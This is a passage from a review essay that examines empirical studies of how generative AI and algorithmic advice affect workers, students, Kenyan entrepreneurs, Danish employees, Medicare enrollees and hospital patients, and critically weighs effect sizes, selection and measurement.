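| Questions afterwards, no earlier access | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Questions afterwards, earlier access | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Access to AI closed three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on the email task. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. A different AI model graded the answers and might have favoured text in an AI's style, but two human graders who didn't know who had used AI gave similar scores to a sample of the answers.

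Once the assistant was gone, much of the benefit disappeared. The less educated group kept a gain of 0.17 SD, while the more educated group's gain of 0.07 was not statistically significant. The remaining gap between the groups, 0.20, is smaller than the 0.30 among people who never had AI, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Using AI did not measurably harm people's understanding of the problem. But the questions came straight after the task and covered the same material, so they don't measure whether anyone became better at solving business problems.

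Among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer than average on the task did far better on the later questions than those who finished quickly, although the two groups' emails had been equally good. The extra effort may have helped them learn, but participants chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have been more conscientious to begin with. Adjusting for age, education and work experience doesn't rule that out.

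In the chat logs, the two groups differed only modestly in how they used the assistant. Both sent about three messages on average. More educated people gave more detailed instructions, while less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the AI's text unchanged. Pasting worked well here because the assistant could produce a good answer from material it already had.

### When the user has to do the learning

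In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) set students a task that AI could not complete for them. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend three days learning how language models work and then take an exam. A randomly chosen group could study only with the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the exam, and the others averaged 48%.

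Skill at using AI significantly predicted who gained from ChatGPT, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define this skill as writing clear prompts and then filtering and checking the answers. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than the rest only if they had this skill. A guide to the main topics, with a suggested order for studying them, seemed to help novices who lacked the skill, though the evidence for that is weak. In Argentina the assistant came with the report and a short tutorial, so users needed less of this skill, which may partly explain why the less educated group did so well.

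Anand and Idan do not make clear how they measured skill with AI. They list it among the students' self-assessments but elsewhere describe it as inferred from behaviour. In addition, 20 students left the group without ChatGPT and only 9 left the group with it, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable. If the students who left were less motivated, the exam results understate the benefit of ChatGPT, but the bias could also go the other way.

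### From assigned use to chosen use

Unequal take-up could cancel the equalising effect found in Argentina. Offering AI raised the share of people using it by about 70 percentage points in both education groups, after subtracting the share of the control group who seem to have used it against the rules. Dividing the effect of the offer by that increase gives an effect on users of about 1.8 SD for less educated people and 1.2 SD for more educated people. If those effects stayed the same, offering AI would widen the gap once take-up among the less educated fell below about two-thirds of take-up among the more educated. With 86% of the more educated using it, as in the trial, the threshold is about 57%.

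Before the trial, 68% of the less educated group and 77% of the more educated group had used AI. That difference is well below the threshold, but having tried AI is a poor predictor of using it at work. The calculation also assumes that people who stop using AI would have gained as much as those who continue. If they would have gained less, take-up could fall further before the gap widened.

Anand and Idan asked students how they liked to study before assigning them to a group. Those who preferred language models tended to be better at using them, but the correlation was only 0.26, so preference explains about 7% of the variation in skill. People who volunteer to use AI would therefore probably gain slightly more than average, but many skilled users would choose not to use it. Some of these skilled users said they liked lectures and studying with other people. The experiment recorded only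 stated preferences and did not let students act on them.

The age-guessing experiment raises the possibility that people who overrate their own judgement might be slow to open an AI tool as well as quick to overrule it. If so, many non-users would have ignored the advice anyway, and results for users would overstate what non-users could gain. Caplin and colleagues can't test this because their participants saw the AI's estimate whether they wanted it or not. Participants also knew roughly how accurate the AI was, which people choosing a tool for themselves often don't.

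Experts can also choose case by case whether to use AI, as radiologists in German breast screening have done. The chest X-ray results give some reason to think this could help, since the AI's predictions improved readings when radiologists were unsure and made them worse when radiologists were confident that nothing was there. A tool with no average benefit when everyone sees it on every case could therefore be useful to radiologists who open it only when in doubt. But they would have to decide before knowing whether the AI's prediction was uncertain, and uncertain predictions did the most harm.

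## Small businesses in Kenya

Business owners who consult AI must decide which problems to ask about and which suggestions are worth the money and effort, whereas a radiologist who consults it about a scan has a fixed question to answer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser and left both decisions to them. The adviser had no detectable average effect on profits and revenue. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well probably gained.

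### The adviser and the trial

The researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés, through Facebook adverts for a paid survey. The adverts didn't mention AI, so AI enthusiasts had no special reason to sign up. Participants had to complete three surveys before the trial began, which probably screened out some less organised owners. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the group to about $340 near the top.

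A randomly selected group of 322 owners could message the adviser for free on WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with instructions to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions and avoid costly or high-tech ideas. Owners could type a number to read more about a suggestion. A short introduction encouraged them to describe their situation in detail and think carefully about which advice to follow. They could ask about any part of their business, and their questions covered crop pests, customers who didn't pay their debts, online payments and new businesses they might start. About 85% sent at least one message, and those who did sent 17 on average.

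The other 318 owners got links to standard business guides. People rarely read such guides, and only one participant mentioned them when describing changes to their business. The researchers provided them mainly so that both groups would feel they had received help. Owners reported their own profits, and the group with AI might otherwise have given more favorable answers.

Some owners in the comparison group probably used AI anyway, which would make both gains and losses from the adviser look smaller. Before the trial, 36% of participants said they used ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers' article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, contradicts this by reporting that 80% had never used generative AI.

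### What the 15% and the 8% refer to

The main outcome is an index of weekly and monthly profits and revenue, from four surveys over the two months after owners got access. Otis and colleagues split owners at the median of the same index, measured before the trial. The table shows the researchers' estimates of the offer's effects.

| Owners | Effect on the index, in SDs | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in profits and revenue |
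|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | +4% |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |
| Difference between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

Imas describes the 15% as a rise in revenue, but it is an average across four measures, which the researchers calculated from the effect on the index. For each measure, they multiplied that effect by the measure's standard deviation and divided by its average before the trial. This gives −8.1% and +15.4% for monthly profits, and −7.4% and +14.0% for weekly revenue.

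This conversion probably used the same average business for both halves, because the stronger half's percentage is 1.91 times the size of the weaker half's on all four measures. Weaker owners earned less than that average, so their loss was probably more than 8% of their own income. Stronger owners earned more than the average, so their gain was probably less than 15% of theirs.

### How precise are the estimates?

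The average effect was not distinguishable from zero, but it could still be useful. The researchers convert its confidence interval to a range from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 14%. That range includes 10%, which is about how much in-person business training raises profits on average, according to a review that Otis and colleagues cite. The trial therefore can't show that the adviser was less effective than in-person training.

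The weaker owners' loss is better supported than the stronger owners' gain. The gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and much of it comes from a few very successful businesses. In the main analysis, the researchers capped the top 1% of results to limit the influence of extreme values. When they capped the top 5% instead, the gain fell from 0.19 to 0.10 SD and the loss grew from 0.09 to 0.13 SD, leaving a gap of about 0.23 SD between the two groups.

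The result also depends on measuring outcomes in shillings. On a scale closer to percentage changes, the gap was 0.14 SD and not statistically significant. Otis and colleagues consider that scale inappropriate because it gives too much weight to businesses reporting almost no profit or revenue. Their objection is reasonable, but the evidence for a wider gap in proportional terms is still fairly weak.

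In other respects the comparison is sound. Before owners got access, the researchers registered their plan to split the results by earlier performance, gender and previous ChatGPT use. Only earlier performance showed a difference, and Otis and colleagues show in the appendix to the published paper that it remains statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. 97% of participants completed all the later surveys. Luck in the earlier results is less of a problem than in the Alibaba trial, because the researchers compared weak performers with AI to equally weak performers without it.

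The version published in Management Science, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a slightly smaller gap of just over 0.20 SD, with a loss of nearly 10% for weaker owners and a possible gain of over 15% for stronger ones. These are new estimates from the same 640 people in 2023, not a replication.

### Did weaker owners ask about harder problems?

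In February 2024 the researchers attributed the gap to task selection. Suppose AI advice raises profits by 4% when an owner asks how to expand, and lowers them by 2% when an owner asks how to rescue a failing business, whoever is asking. If three-quarters of weaker owners ask about rescue and three-quarters of stronger owners ask about expansion, the weaker group loses 0.5% on average and the stronger group gains 2.5%. AI then widens the gap even though it helps both groups equally on any given question. (Task selection can distort a trial in other ways too, for instance when software developers keep some of their work out of it.)

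To test this, Otis and colleagues used the same kind of method as the customer support study to score about 1,300 business questions. Each score showed whether the question's meaning was closer to that of a question from a business in serious trouble or one from a business with few problems. A question from a shoe seller facing bankruptcy scored near the top, and one from a cereal seller who wanted to expand after two good years scored near the bottom. Weaker owners' questions were 0.22 SD harder on average, though the p-value was 0.10. Counting each message separately gave a similar difference, with a p-value of 0.04.

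Even if this difference is real, it looks far too small to explain the result. If difficulty follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.22 SD means that about 54% of weaker owners and 46% of stronger ones have questions on the harder side of the midpoint. For that difference of 8 or 9 percentage points to produce a 0.27 SD gap in business performance, the effect of AI would have to be about 3 SD better for owners with easier questions than for those with harder ones, which is more than ten times the gap itself. The measure of difficulty is crude, so the true difference may be larger than 0.22 SD, but it would have to be much larger to explain the result.

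Hard problems alone also can't explain a loss. Because the adviser was offered at random, weak owners without it had equally hard problems. If the advice had only been useless, the two groups would have done equally well, so owners must have lost money by acting on it, or by spending time on it that they needed for something else.

Later versions of the paper drop this explanation, although Imas still gives it. In the later analysis, Otis and colleagues sorted the questions into ten topics and found no clear difference between weaker and stronger owners. The two groups also sent similar numbers of messages, of similar length. A program trained to guess from an owner's messages whether the business was weak or strong was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and it did equally badly when given the AI's answers. This doesn't completely rule out harder questions, because with a difference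 of 0.22 SD even an ideal program would guess correctly only about 54% of the time, which is within the margin of error. But the evidence for task selection in this trial was already weak, and the later analysis doesn't strengthen it.

### Choosing advice and carrying it out

The researchers now think the two groups got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Users received about 24 suggestions each on average, and both groups seem to have followed some of them, because words from the AI's answers tended to reappear when owners described what they had changed, even after adjusting for the words in the owners' questions.

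Stronger owners described more specific changes. One found another source of power for use during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Stronger owners with the adviser used about 20% more uncommon words than similar owners without it, which the researchers treat as a sign of changes tailored to the business. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to mention the AI. Among weaker owners, the difference was 2 points and not statistically significant. Weaker owners with the adviser more often mentioned discounts or advertising, which may not bring in enough customers to cover their cost.

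However, the figures on discounts and advertising fit this explanation less well than they first appear to. In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues report that 41% of weaker owners without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and that the adviser raised this by 12 percentage points, to 53%. The figure was already 55% among stronger owners without AI, so the adviser moved weaker owners towards what stronger owners were already doing. Discounts may still have been wrong for the weaker owners' businesses, or the owners may have carried them out badly, but the survey answers can't show which. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, and did not link individual changes to later profits.

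Weaker owners might have lacked more than judgement. "Weaker" here means lower profits and revenue, which could also result from having less cash, a worse location or a poor line of trade. An owner without savings, for example, may have to abandon an advertising campaign before it pays off. Two months is also a short time to judge an investment, and some of the weaker owners' losses could be spending that paid off later. Part of the stronger owners' gain may come from how they reported their profits, if those who were grateful to the AI also described their results more favourably.

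A study could separate some of these explanations by giving some owners a single recommendation and others a list, or by giving some owners money to carry out the advice. Another option is to add a person who helps owners choose. In a Columbia Business School article, David Holtz, one of the researchers, mentions some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap, and says the adviser itself costs only a few dollars per participant.

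The study used GPT-4, an older model, with only a page of instructions and no further training for the task. Those instructions made it produce a list of suggestions every time. Current models are much more capable, and an adviser built on one could ask owners about their cash and customers, then recommend one step. That might well prevent the losses if they came from poor choices among generic suggestions, but it would help less if the owners' main problem was a lack of money.

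### A debating competition

Otis and colleagues compare their trial with five earlier experiments, including the one on customer support. In all five, the researchers or the employer decided what people would use AI for, and weaker performers gained more than stronger ones. In Kenya, where the business owners made that choice themselves, weaker performers did worse with AI. The freedom to choose the task may explain the different results, but running a business also differs from writing a memo in many other ways.

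In the debating experiment mentioned earlier, everyone had the same kind of task. Roldán (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, gave randomly chosen students AI support to prepare for a series of one-on-one debates. The three-day trial involved 142 undergraduates in law, economics or business, according to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*. The abler students gained significantly more from AI, so the equalising effect can fail even when people can't choose their tasks.

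The Kenyan owners and the debaters both had to do further work with the AI's output, whereas a support agent can send a suggested reply unchanged and the Argentine participants could paste in a good email. A debater has to turn prepared material into answers to an opponent's unpredictable arguments, and a shopkeeper has to pick a suggestion and make it work. The user's own ability still matters in both cases, so AI may add to the advantage of people who already have that ability.

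The speed and clarity of feedback may also matter. An agent who sends a bad reply often finds out within minutes, but a shopkeeper may take weeks to notice that a discount is losing money, and might then blame the season or a competitor. Neither experiment tested this, but slow, unclear feedback could help explain why owners kept following advice that hurt them.

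## Who uses AI at work: Danish workers and chatbot logs

In the Kenyan study, researchers decided who got the AI adviser, but most workers decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, sometimes before their employer has a policy on it. Surveys can include both users and non-users, while chatbot companies' logs contain only users. In Danish surveys, workers who took up ChatGPT were younger, less experienced and more often male than others in their occupation, and they already earned slightly more.

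### Earnings from before ChatGPT

If a survey finds that ChatGPT users earn more, the tool may have raised their pay, or better-paid people may have been quicker to try it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, could separate these explanations because Statistics Denmark can match each survey reply to the person's tax and employment records. They used earnings from 2022, which ChatGPT can hardly have affected because OpenAI released it at the end of November that year.

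The researchers invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations where a chatbot could plausibly halve the time some tasks take, including teaching, accounting and software development. About 18,000 completed the survey between November 2023 and January 2024. A response rate that low could easily have left ChatGPT enthusiasts overrepresented, but records show that respondents resembled the full group in age, sex, experience, earnings and wealth. The researchers also randomly varied the reward for taking part to see whether people who needed more persuading differed from the rest, and their findings held up after adjusting for such differences.

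Overall, 41% of the workers had used ChatGPT for work, from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. The table compares people in the same occupation.

| Comparison | Difference in share who had used ChatGPT for work | Same, adjusted for the other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −15.9 points | −13.8 points |
| Ten years older | −7.0 points | −6.8 points |
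| Ten more years in the occupation | −13.6 points | −6.3 points |
| Twice the earnings in 2022 | +1.5 points | +5.7 points |

The difference by earnings grows after adjustment because young and inexperienced workers use ChatGPT more but earn less. It is still modest, since a worker would have to earn about 3.4 times as much to be 10 percentage points more likely to use ChatGPT. (The paper gives an increase of 122%, which seems to be a difference in logarithms misread as a percentage.) School grades and years of education did not predict use.

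These results only partly support the idea that workers who are already doing well are more likely to use AI. Inexperienced workers, who gained most in the customer support study, were more likely to use ChatGPT. Among people of similar age and experience, higher earners used it more, but earnings are a rough measure of skill. The difference between men and women was much larger, and 11.8 points of it remained among colleagues in the same workplace with similar tasks.

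### Expected gains did not predict use well

On average, workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks. But only 23% of those who expected that saving on a task planned to use ChatGPT for it in the next two weeks. The correlation between expected savings and past use was just 0.19.

Among people who expected a large saving but didn't plan to use ChatGPT, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted ChatGPT. Fewer than 9% worried about losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. Women expected about the same savings as men but more often said they needed training, while men more often mentioned employer restrictions and confidential data.

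Humlum and Vestergaard also showed a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. This changed the workers' beliefs for at least two weeks, but they used the tool no more than before. Pessimism about the benefits therefore probably wasn't what kept workers from using it more.

Workers' expected gains from AI are a poor predictor of whether they use it. If the same is true of actual gains, users gain little more than non-users would, and results for users should apply fairly well to non-users. However, the survey did not measure actual gains, and people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

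### A pay gap that was already there

The researchers ran another survey in late 2024, this time covering all chatbots, and got about 25,000 replies from 7,000 workplaces. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares users with similar non-users whose employers did not encourage AI. Users earned about 9% more than these non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if it did not. These gaps already existed in November 2022. The researchers made the same kind of before-and-after comparison as the customer support study and found no change in users' relative earnings. They could rule out an average effect above 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of the pay difference was therefore selection on levels.

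Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes. The faster growth may not be due to chatbots, because people often change occupation for better pay. The right comparison is with non-users who also moved. The survey also asked about chatbots after the moves had happened, and the researchers note that people may turn to a chatbot because they are new to a job.

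### Why users saved 2.8% of their hours

People in the 2024 survey reported saving an average of 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot. This came to 2.8% of all their working hours (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*). Trials in some of the same occupations had found gains of more than 15%.

Much of the difference arises because the trials concentrated on jobs that suit chatbots, such as customer support, marketing and programming. Danish workers in those jobs also reported the largest time savings, while teachers, accountants and financial advisers reported about half as much. The typical user also opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and spent just 5% to 6% of their hours on those days actively using it. A large gain on one task can be small over a week. If AI cuts writing time by 37%, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, someone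 who spends a tenth of their week writing saves 3.7% of the week.

Employers also affect how much time chatbots save. Marketing professionals whose employers encouraged chatbots saved 6.8% of their hours, while teachers whose schools did not encourage them saved 0.6%. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that trials measure what AI can do when an organisation introduces it carefully, which many workplaces don't do.

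Users at workplaces that encouraged the tools were 10% to 40% more likely to report benefits, or reported larger ones, depending on the measure. In theory, encouragement should lower the average benefit among users, because it brings in people who had less reason to use the tool, so the researchers infer that encouragement makes the tools more useful. That is plausible, but encouragement was not assigned at random, and employers that encourage the tools may also be better managed. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, which is somewhat reassuring, though they are poor measures of good management. Employees may also exaggerate the benefits of a tool their managers like.

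Self-selection among workers probably can't explain why the 2.8% figure is so low. Trials estimate the average effect on everyone who takes part, while the 2.8% covers only people who chose to use chatbots. If those people gain more than non-users would, the average for all workers would be even lower, and the gap with the trials would be wider. The gap would also be wider if users overstated their savings.

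The 2.8% is also two years old. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes newer US survey data in which more workers use AI, they use it more often, and they save more time.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

The gap between men's and women's use of chatbots has narrowed. In Denmark, the share of workers who had used ChatGPT for work rose from 40% in 2023 to 49% in 2024, and the gender gap within occupations fell from 15.9 to 12.3 percentage points. The gap appears to have narrowed more among American adults. eMarketer's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* (2026) reports a Pew Research survey in which 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots in 2026, up 11 and 19 points since 2024. This implies that the gap fell from 11 points to 3. The article calls this daily use, but the figures are consistent with the 49% of adults who have ever used a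 chatbot. They also include use at home, so the gap at work could still be wider.

Employers may have contributed to the change in Denmark, since most of their chatbot initiatives began between the two surveys. Encouragement was associated with a rise in take-up from 47% to 83% and a fall in the gender gap from 12 percentage points to 5. Where employers provided training, the gap was 3.6 points. Bans cut use by about two-thirds but left around 80% of the gap in place. In the 2026 analysis, which separates the initiatives, take-up was 41% where employers did nothing and 93% where they combined encouragement, training and a company chatbot. These figures count anyone who has ever used a chatbot at work. Daily use was only 28% even where employers did all three, and encouragement without training may have widened the gender gap in frequent use.

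There is less evidence that older workers are catching up. The Danish age gap was about 40% smaller in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but this compares workplaces at a single point in time, so it doesn't show a trend. Imas cites a ManpowerGroup survey in which regular use of AI rose by 13% in 2025 while confidence in using it fell by 18%. Confidence fell most among the oldest workers.

The income gap in AI use appears to be persistent. Imas cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff, and notes that poorer countries show little sign of catching up in their use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% of US chief executives used generative AI at work, compared with 11% of fast-food and counter workers. Some of that difference reflects what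 the jobs involve, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of income.

45% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Bick and colleagues asked people which tasks they did and which of those they did with AI. The task explained 11% of the variation in AI use. Adding sex, age, race and education raised this to only 13%, while accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%.

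This finding is consistent with large demographic gaps, because even a large gap can explain very little of the variation between people. For example, if 56% of men and 44% of women use a tool, sex accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in use. In the survey, people of the same sex, age and education who do the same task often make different choices about whether to use AI.

Some of those differences may come from practice. Workers were more likely to use AI for a task if their other tasks were ones people commonly do with AI, even compared with others in the same broad occupation. Bick and colleagues think people learn to use AI where it clearly helps and then try it elsewhere. That would make getting started especially important, and could help explain why training and encouragement are associated with so much more use. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also finds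 a close link between encouragement and use, within and between countries in Europe and the US.

### Whose conversations are in the logs?

Surveys rarely reach enough people in each occupation to give precise figures, whereas chatbot companies have millions of conversations. Economists use these logs to score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do or assist with. They can then check whether employment has fallen in the more exposed occupations. But the scores also depend on who uses the chatbot. Yin and Ogut measure this with a ratio:

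**representation = occupation's share of conversations ÷ occupation's share of employment**

A value of 1 means that the occupation appears in the logs in proportion to its size. The ratios in the table are based on US employment and on Claude conversations from early 2026. The enterprise column covers businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

| Occupation group | Share of employment | Share of consumer conversations | Share of enterprise conversations | Representation, consumer | Representation, enterprise |
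|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Education and libraries | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Relative to employment, the consumer logs contain about 120 times as many conversations for computing as for food preparation. But in a December 2024 survey that Yin and Ogut use for comparison, computing workers were only four times as likely to use generative AI at work (48%) as workers in a group of service jobs that includes food preparation (12%). Most of the imbalance must therefore come from other differences, such as how often people use AI and whether they choose Claude or another chatbot.

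Misclassification adds to it. The companies usually don't know a user's job, so a program matches each conversation to a task from its text. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations ended up under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer polishing a contract can look like an editor. Across tasks, the correlation between log-based measures and the survey is below 0.4. (Safety figures drawn from conversations also depend on who is talking to the chatbot and about what.)

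### One employment analysis, many answers

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure score matters by running the same analysis with ten scores on 13.1 million US census survey records from 2015 to 2024. They estimated how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher. Excluding the scores they had corrected for representation, the estimated fall ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points, a factor of 1.9.

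They describe this as the result of changing only the platform, but both extremes come from the consumer version of Claude, in December 2024 and February 2026. The mix of users changed over those 14 months, and so did the model and what people asked it to do. The regressions also cover different numbers of records, from 8.6 to 12.3 million, because some occupations lack some scores. The user base is therefore a likely cause of the variation, but other causes are possible.

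Yin and Ogut then compared Claude's consumer and enterprise logs, using a score that combines conversation shares with ratings of which tasks AI can do. The consumer logs implied that employment fell by 0.08 to 0.10 points, and the enterprise logs that it rose by 0.02 to 0.06. Yin and Ogut attribute the opposite signs to the different users, because both sets of logs come from the same company and go through the same classifier.

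The contrast is weaker than it sounds because none of the enterprise estimates is distinguishable from zero. Yin and Ogut also found significant falls of about 0.15 points when they used the enterprise conversation shares alone, without the ratings. How a researcher builds the score can evidently matter as much as whose conversations go into it.

### Reweighting to the workforce

Dividing each occupation's score by its representation should remove the influence of which occupations use the chatbot. This adjustment reduced the estimated fall in employment by 93% for the main Claude-based score (from 0.139 to 0.010 points) and by 42% for a score based on Microsoft's Copilot (from 0.191 to 0.110). Yin and Ogut expected a smaller correction for Copilot because its scores were already closer to the make-up of the workforce.

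The reweighted Claude score may partly measure how many people do a job rather than how much of the job AI could do, and some of the 93% reduction could come from that. Before reweighting, the most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. Afterwards they were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations. The paper acknowledges that if a score consists only of conversation shares, reweighting turns it into employment shares.

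Reweighting doesn't remove the bias that arises because people choose which tasks to bring to the chatbot. Yin and Ogut assume that this bias runs in the same direction as the bias from the mix of occupations, and that it doesn't reverse the order of the raw and reweighted estimates. They conclude that the true fall in employment lies between 0.010 and 0.139 points, but acknowledge that the published logs alone can't confirm these assumptions.

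Even if the assumption is correct, the truth may not lie in that range. Suppose AI has no effect on employment, the mix of occupations biases the estimate by −0.13, and the choice of tasks biases it by −0.01. The raw estimate is then −0.14 and the reweighted one is −0.01, so the true value of zero isn't between them. When two biases point the same way and add up, removing one leaves the estimate still too far in that direction. The truth would lie between the estimates if the remaining bias pointed the other way and were smaller than the one removed. The biases combine in a more complicated way in the paper's model, but the stated assumption still doesn't rule out cases like this.

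The remaining bias could also be substantial. Reweighting removed only about half of the variation in the employment estimate between successive releases of the Claude logs. For six of the ten scores, employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before 2022, although an earlier passage in the paper reports no such trends for seven of the ten. The estimates are therefore stronger evidence that these scores are fragile than they are of AI's effect on jobs.

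Yin and Ogut also compared exposure with official projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the Claude-based score had projected growth 0.70 points lower over the decade, or 0.38 points lower after reweighting. When they replaced the score with the share of workers who said in a representative survey that they used AI, occupations with more AI use had projected growth 1.67 points higher. Chief executives and programmers use AI a lot, but heavy use could mean either that AI is replacing their work or that it is helping them do more of it.

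## Who accepts AI advice: insurance buyers, patients and freelancers

The Danish surveys did not measure what non-users would have gained from ChatGPT. In *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2024) tried to estimate how non-users would have responded to a tool that advised older Americans on choosing drug insurance. They predicted that people who ignored an invitation to try the tool would have responded to it more than those who signed up did.

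### Three versions of the same website

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65, covers prescription drugs through private plans. Members can change plan once a year, but fewer than 10% do. When the trial ran in late 2016, Californians could choose from 22 plans. Each plan covers different drugs on different terms, so the cheapest plan for each person depends on which drugs they take.

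The researchers' tool imported a user's drug list from their medical records and estimated what they would pay under each plan. It then calculated a score out of 100 using only this cost and the plan's official quality rating, from one to five stars. The tool was a simple scoring algorithm, not a chatbot.

According to an earlier version of the paper, *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (2019), the researchers wrote to 29,451 patients of a medical group in and around Palo Alto, offering a $50 gift certificate for taking part, and 1,185 people (4%) enrolled. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to three groups, and they learned what their group would get only when they logged in.

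| Group | People | What they saw | Effect of the offer on switching | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 384 | A reminder to review their plan and links to public resources | | |
| Information only | 391 | Each plan's cost and stars, sorted by a hidden score | +1 point | +2 points |
| Information and recommendation | 410 | The same list with scores, and the top three plans marked as recommended | +8 points | +10 points |

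In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. Using the version with recommendations raised switching by 10 percentage points, or 36%, and lowered users' expected costs for 2017 by $116. The 10-point figure is the 8-point effect of the offer divided by the 81% take-up among people who answered the final survey. The information-only version had no clear effect on switching, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

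Switching plans helps people only if the new plan suits them better, and the score depends on an assumption about how much quality is worth. In the 2024 paper, Bundorf and colleagues estimate that people who saw recommendations would pay 37% less for an extra star of quality than people who saw only the information. The tool therefore seems to have changed what people wanted from a plan as well as what they knew about it.

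### Users were already shopping around

People who used the version with recommendations were 17 percentage points more likely to switch than people who used neither version. The tool caused 10 points of that gap. The other 7 were selection on levels, meaning that these users would have been more likely to switch even without the tool. Comparing users with non-users would therefore have overstated the tool's effect by 70%.

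Bundorf and colleagues treat the 7 points as a minimum because the non-users in this comparison include the whole control group, most of whom would probably have used the software if they could. Only about 40% of the non-users would have turned it down, so the difference between willing and unwilling people is probably closer to 7 ÷ 0.4, or about 17 points.

The control group provides a more direct check, because its members had to log in to find out that they weren't getting the tool. Those who logged in were 21 percentage points more likely to switch than those who didn't. The reminder they saw may have caused some of this difference, but the researchers cite evidence that such reminders have little effect.

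### Predicting the response of people who never joined

The trial produced no results for the 96% of people who didn't enrol, but the medical group's records included ten characteristics of everyone invited, such as age, sex, race, number of drugs and use of online patient records. The researchers used a program that searches these characteristics for groups of participants in whom the offer had an unusually large or small effect. It might first split people by age, then split the older ones by whether they messaged their doctor online. The program repeats this many times on random parts of the data and averages the results. This gives a predicted effect for any combination of the ten characteristics, including those of people who never enrolled.

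For the version with recommendations, the predicted effect of the offer on switching was about 9 percentage points for people who enrolled and 12 for people who didn't. People with larger predicted effects were less likely to enroll, which is negative selection on gains if a larger response means a larger gain. The fifth of people with the largest predicted effects were older and more often women, and only 40% of them had ever used their online records, compared with 99% of the fifth with the smallest predicted effects.

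These predictions are hard to trust. With about 300 survey responses per group, the researchers could not rule out that the offer had the same effect on everyone. Predicted effects differ most between people who had used online records and people who had not, but 96% of participants had used them. Only about 40 of the 928 people who answered the final survey had not, and they were spread over three groups. Among everyone invited, 31% had not used online records. The paper reports very small standard errors for the difference between people who enrolled and people who didn't, but these are based on the 29,451 people invited and ignore the uncertainty in the predictions.

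The method also assumes that people with the same ten characteristics respond alike whether or not they enrol. That may well be false, since someone who ignores two letters about a study of drug plans might also ignore a recommended plan.

A second analysis gives a less striking result. The researchers estimated how much each person could save by choosing the recommended plan instead of the one they would probably pick. About 4% of people enrolled, whether their potential savings were large or small. Neither analysis supports the hope that an optional tool will mainly attract the people it would help most.

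Even if the predictions are right, the correction is fairly small. The average predicted effect of the offer was 11 points for everyone invited and 9 for those who enrolled. The correction might be larger elsewhere, because the people invited lived in one of the richest and most computer-literate parts of the country.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested a chatbot at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Patients who booked online with a doctor in the exposed part of the trial had a random 50% chance of receiving a link to the chatbot. Those who received it could describe their symptoms and ask questions before seeing the doctor. Visits with the doctor lasted about nine minutes on average.

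Patients who had a link to the chatbot used it before 998 of 5,828 visits (17%). With other characteristics held equal, use was about 6 percentage points higher for patients ten years younger, 5.5 points higher for men, 6.6 points higher for people in formal employment, and 2.4 points higher for people on their first visit during the trial.

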